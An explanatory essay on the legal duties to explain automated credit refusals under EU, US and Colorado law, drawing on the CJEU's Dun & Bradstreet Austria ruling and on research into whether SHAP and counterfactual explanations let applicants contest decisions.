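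None of these measures covers applicants, who receive a letter and have no panel to open. The lender could count how many recipients dispute a fact in their record, how many of those disputes succeed, and how many applicants return with the stated problem resolved and are then approved. It could also send a random half of refused applicants a letter that adds the record behind the main reason, such as the missed payments, their dates and the account they belong to. If more people in that half than in the other get another person's arrears removed from their file, the added detail has helped them correct an error, a benefit that ratings of the letter's clarity would not measure.

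## Legal duties to explain and what the cases show

A lender can choose what its loan officers see, but the law sets a minimum for what a refused applicant can obtain. European and American rules both call for an explanation of how the lender reached its decision, but none requires SHAP, LIME or any other particular method. The rules differ in which decisions they cover, how much the applicant learns and who can check whether the explanation is true.

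### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that her finances were not good enough. CK asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to receive about such a decision.

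The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not explain her score. The ruling became final, but the company provided nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done enough. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed:

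- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's account. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court whether "meaningful" information has to be complete enough for the person to verify it.

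In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, because its purpose is to let people state their view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would meet this standard. The complexity of the company's system did not excuse it from this duty. If the company had told her one result and given the phone operator another, it also had to explain the difference.

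The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The press release *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) adds that the person must be able to understand which personal data were used and how. People can check whether the data are correct under a separate part of the same right of access, which entitles them to a copy of their data.

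Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company relying on secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires balancing the competing interests in each case.

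In terms of the five claims, the words "actually applied" require faithfulness, and the purpose of contesting the decision requires usefulness. The judgment gives CK no general way to test faithfulness herself, so she may have to persuade an authority or a court to check. This is a serious gap for someone who receives a neat but false explanation, which need not contain anything suspicious. CK's case was unusual because her good score plainly contradicted the refusal.

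### Three European duties

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those that have legal or similarly serious effects and are based "solely" on automated processing. A company cannot always avoid these rules by leaving the last step to someone else. In an earlier ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court treated the agency's score as the decision because it played a "determining role" in what the lender did, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A lender is therefore unlikely to avoid the rules by having an officer refuse everyone with a bad score, but it may do so if the officer weighs the score with other evidence.

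Two newer laws reach further into decisions that people share with software:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the applicant can obtain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic; usually also human intervention and a chance to contest | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18 | Credit checks on consumers that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks; a chance to respond; a review of the decision | 20 November 2026 |
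| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with serious effects that rely on a high-risk AI system, such as one that scores people for credit | A clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 in principle, but see below |

The directive is the most useful of the three for a borrower because it applies even when automated processing is only part of the assessment. It binds lenders through national laws, so the procedure varies by country, and it does not cover mortgages.

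Article 86 falls under the AI Act's general starting date, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the rules on those systems, including the classification of credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, so an applicant cannot count on Article 86 before then. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It will therefore probably add little for consumer loans and more in areas such as hiring.

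A counterfactual fits well with the Court's suggestion about different data if the lender has checked it by rerunning its model. A SHAP list fits less well because, although it can help show which data mattered, its values don't measure how much the score would change if those data were different.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B have required American lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Telling applicants only that they did not reach the lender's minimum score is not enough. The official commentary on the regulation advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also requires lenders to disclose the real reason, such as the age of a car, even when the applicant may not see how it relates to credit. The duty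 thus puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, although lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this duty to complex models in a 2022 circular. A lender could not use a model if its complexity prevented the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote said that post-hoc explanations approximate the model and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from the standard form if it was not the true one.

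The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act and the regulation still stand, so lenders owe the same reasons as before, but they no longer have the bureau's official statement that an unvalidated SHAP list is not good enough. The best commercial tools did far better than random selection in Blattner and colleagues' tests, but their results differed between models, so a lender still has good reason to validate its own results.

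The commentary, written with points-based scorecards in mind, lets lenders choose how they select reasons, and that choice can determine what the applicant learns. For example, a lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for people who only just passed, which in SHAP's terms are two different baselines.

For the invented applicant, arrears rank first and income second when the baseline is an average over everyone. The baseline could instead be the people who passed with scores closest to the 0.40 cut-off. They have a comfortable income and arrears, and they score 0.35. Because the applicant also has arrears, arrears get zero and income gets the whole difference of 0.45. The same refusal can therefore produce a letter that cites both arrears and income or one that cites only income. If the arrears are actually someone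 else's, only the first letter gives the applicant a chance to notice the mistake.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's broader 2024 AI law and covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about lending, jobs, housing and several other areas. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the organisation that used the tool must describe in plain language the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain how to ask for more information, including the tool's version and the types and sources of personal data used.

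The affected person can then have factual errors in the data corrected, though not predictions or scores, and can request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not simply default to the tool's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. The statute does not expressly require the notice to the applicant to list those factors, so the federal duty to give reasons remains important for loans. A federal credit notice counts towards the Colorado duty only if it also meets Colorado's requirements.

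These duties start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the company xAI could delay them. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), says that the attorney general must issue detailed rules by the same date and that some organisations are exempt to the extent that they comply with other laws. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. An applicant who receives a false description can complain, but the statute creates no new right to sue.

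### Why an explanation may not overturn a decision

Much of this law assumes that an applicant who understands a decision can contest it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that explanations usually don't give applicants enough to do so. Someone seeking recourse accepts the refusal and asks what to change, while someone contesting it argues that it was wrong from the start.

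A lender's refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because the lender misjudged the risk indicated by the applicant's true details and so refused someone who met its own cut-off. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether an applicant can establish either error by combining an explanation with a sound rule of thumb.

Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns £29,900, and a counterfactual shows that £30,100 would have been enough. If people this similar should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval at £30,100. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict implies an error somewhere near the applicant, and they give counterexamples in which the decision about the applicant is correct.

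LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. In one of the examples, it indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve the chance of approval, which seems absurd. If LIME's approximation is close enough, the model's probabilities must be wrong for some similar applicants, but they may still fall on the right side of the cut-off, so that every decision is correct. An anchor that conflicts with a good reason for lending can show that the model makes a wrong decision about a similar applicant, but not necessarily about this one.

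The proofs do not cover SHAP, but Freiesleben and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for other explanations too. The earlier theorems on how little can be inferred about neighbouring cases from a SHAP value give no reason to expect SHAP to do better.

They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The simplest is proof that the lender used wrong data, together with a rerun of the model showing that the correct data would change the decision. Applicants need to see their data and test a limited number of alternative inputs to produce this evidence. The lender can hardly reject the result without doubting the model it relies on.

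Another is evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information does not increase an ideal model's errors on average. In practice, however, a lender seldom has a second model that accepts whatever an applicant sends in, so somebody has to judge how much the contract matters.

The third kind is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting point, and other choices would have produced models of similar accuracy that treat some applicants differently. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. Either 30 or 70 of them are wrong, depending on which decision is right, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this person.

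This is a good reason to review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. The 30 per cent describes the element of chance in choosing a model. Once the chosen model has refused, the refusal may still be correct despite the split. The split does show that the lender's evidence doesn't settle the matter, and a lender could reasonably ask for more information before deciding.

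Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. The regulation does grant access to data, and the right to state one's view lets applicants submit new facts. The Court's remark about different data partly supports testing alternative inputs, though a lender could satisfy it with a few results it chooses. The judgment doesn't cover disagreement among models, so that part of the argument is a proposal about what the law should mean.

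### What counterfactuals can do for an applicant

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They count information as enough if it shows a serious possibility of error and so should trigger a review, even if it would not overturn the decision by itself. By this standard, a counterfactual such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is a strong ground for complaint, whether or not race was the main reason for the rejection.

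This does not contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately leave discrimination aside and consider only whether a decision is accurate by the decision-maker's own standards. The right counterfactual for a discrimination complaint is hard to get. Software written to help people succeed next time looks for things they can change, such as savings, whereas a complaint of discrimination usually concerns things they cannot, such as race or age, so an explanation that serves one purpose will rarely serve the other.

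Changing one protected characteristic at a time can miss discrimination against a combination of them. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Checking every combination of ten characteristics can take 1,023 tests, and more if some characteristics have more than two possible values. The company also has an interest in choosing a harmless explanation from the many true ones.

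Other grounds for complaint require knowledge that the explanation doesn't supply. Huang and Grote imagine a health model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegan diets are often low in iron. The generalization is sound, but it doesn't apply to this patient, who has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case causes excess iron. A counterfactual about his diet helps only if he or an adviser knows enough medicine to see the problem.

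Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field. The number is limited because unlimited queries could allow someone to copy the model or infer private data. Answering these questions would cost more than sending an automatic letter, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable. But the choice of questions would no longer belong to the party with a reason to avoid awkward ones, a change that no improvement in the explanation method can make.

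### One refusal and three possible errors

The invented applicant with a low income and arrears scored 0.80, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.40. Suppose the letter contains either the SHAP list, with arrears first and income second, or one counterfactual: with a comfortable income, the applicant would have been approved. Both are accurate. The refusal could still be wrong in three ways:

| Error | SHAP list | Counterfactual about income | Evidence that would help |
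|---|---|---|---|
| The arrears belong to a stranger | Exposes it, if the applicant knows that she has none | Hides it | A copy of the data used, and a rerun |
| The lender treats pay during maternity leave as her normal income | Names income but not the rule | Names income but not the rule | The definition of "income", and results for others who took leave |
| She would have repaid | Does not show it | Does not show it | New facts, and someone able to weigh them |

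If the data are wrong, whether the applicant can spot the error depends on which facts the letter mentions. Software designed for recourse would probably choose the counterfactual about income, since nobody can undo past arrears. The applicant might then spend a year looking for better-paid work when correcting the record would have brought her score down to 0.30 at once. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, a mortgage refused because of a mistaken debt-to-income ratio, and conclude that the bank should ask applicants to confirm their data. This is cheaper than any explanation and does not depend on which facts the letter happens to mention.

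The unfair rule is harder to see because it is part of how the lender prepares its data. The model has no column for sex, so changing her sex would not change her score, and a test for direct discrimination would find no problem. If the lender used her normal salary instead, she would score 0.35 and be approved. She could discover this only if the lender told her how it calculates income. Deciding whether the rule is unlawful may also require figures on how it affects women and men.

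The prediction may be wrong about her even if the score is accurate, because one in five applicants like her would repay. If she is one of them, the refusal is a mistake even though it follows the lender's policy, and no explanation of the model can identify her as an exception. The letter can still help indirectly. If it mentions income, she knows to send the contract for her new job, and the lender can rerun the model with her new salary. If she offers a guarantor instead, and the model has no field for one, only a person can take that into account.

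The score may also be too high for everyone in her position. If so, both explanations would faithfully describe a bad estimate. Finding the error would require repayment records for similar applicants, which the lender may lack because it refused to lend to them.

### The records behind the letter

Dun & Bradstreet's difficulty was partly one of records. It had given CK an account that did not match the assessment the phone operator received, and a dated copy of what it sent to each of them would have made the mismatch obvious. A lender that wants to answer an applicant, a regulator or a court needs to keep at least:

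- the exact data that the model received, with the source and date of each item and the definition of each feature
- the model version, the score, the cut-off and any other rule that affected the decision
- the explanation method, its version and settings, the baseline and any random seed
- the letter as sent, as well as the numbers behind it
- any correction, new evidence or rerun, and what the reviewer looked at and decided

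The lender must also keep the old model in working order. Without it, the lender can't say a year later what the result would have been with a different income or a corrected record. Colorado requires organisations to keep the records needed to show compliance, such as version identifiers and change logs, for at least three years. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months.

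In Europe, the lender still needs these records when they contain trade secrets, because it may have to give the protected details to an authority or a court. The reviewer's notes need as much care as the model's output, because notes that contain only the score and the SHAP list are not evidence that anyone checked whose arrears were on the file.
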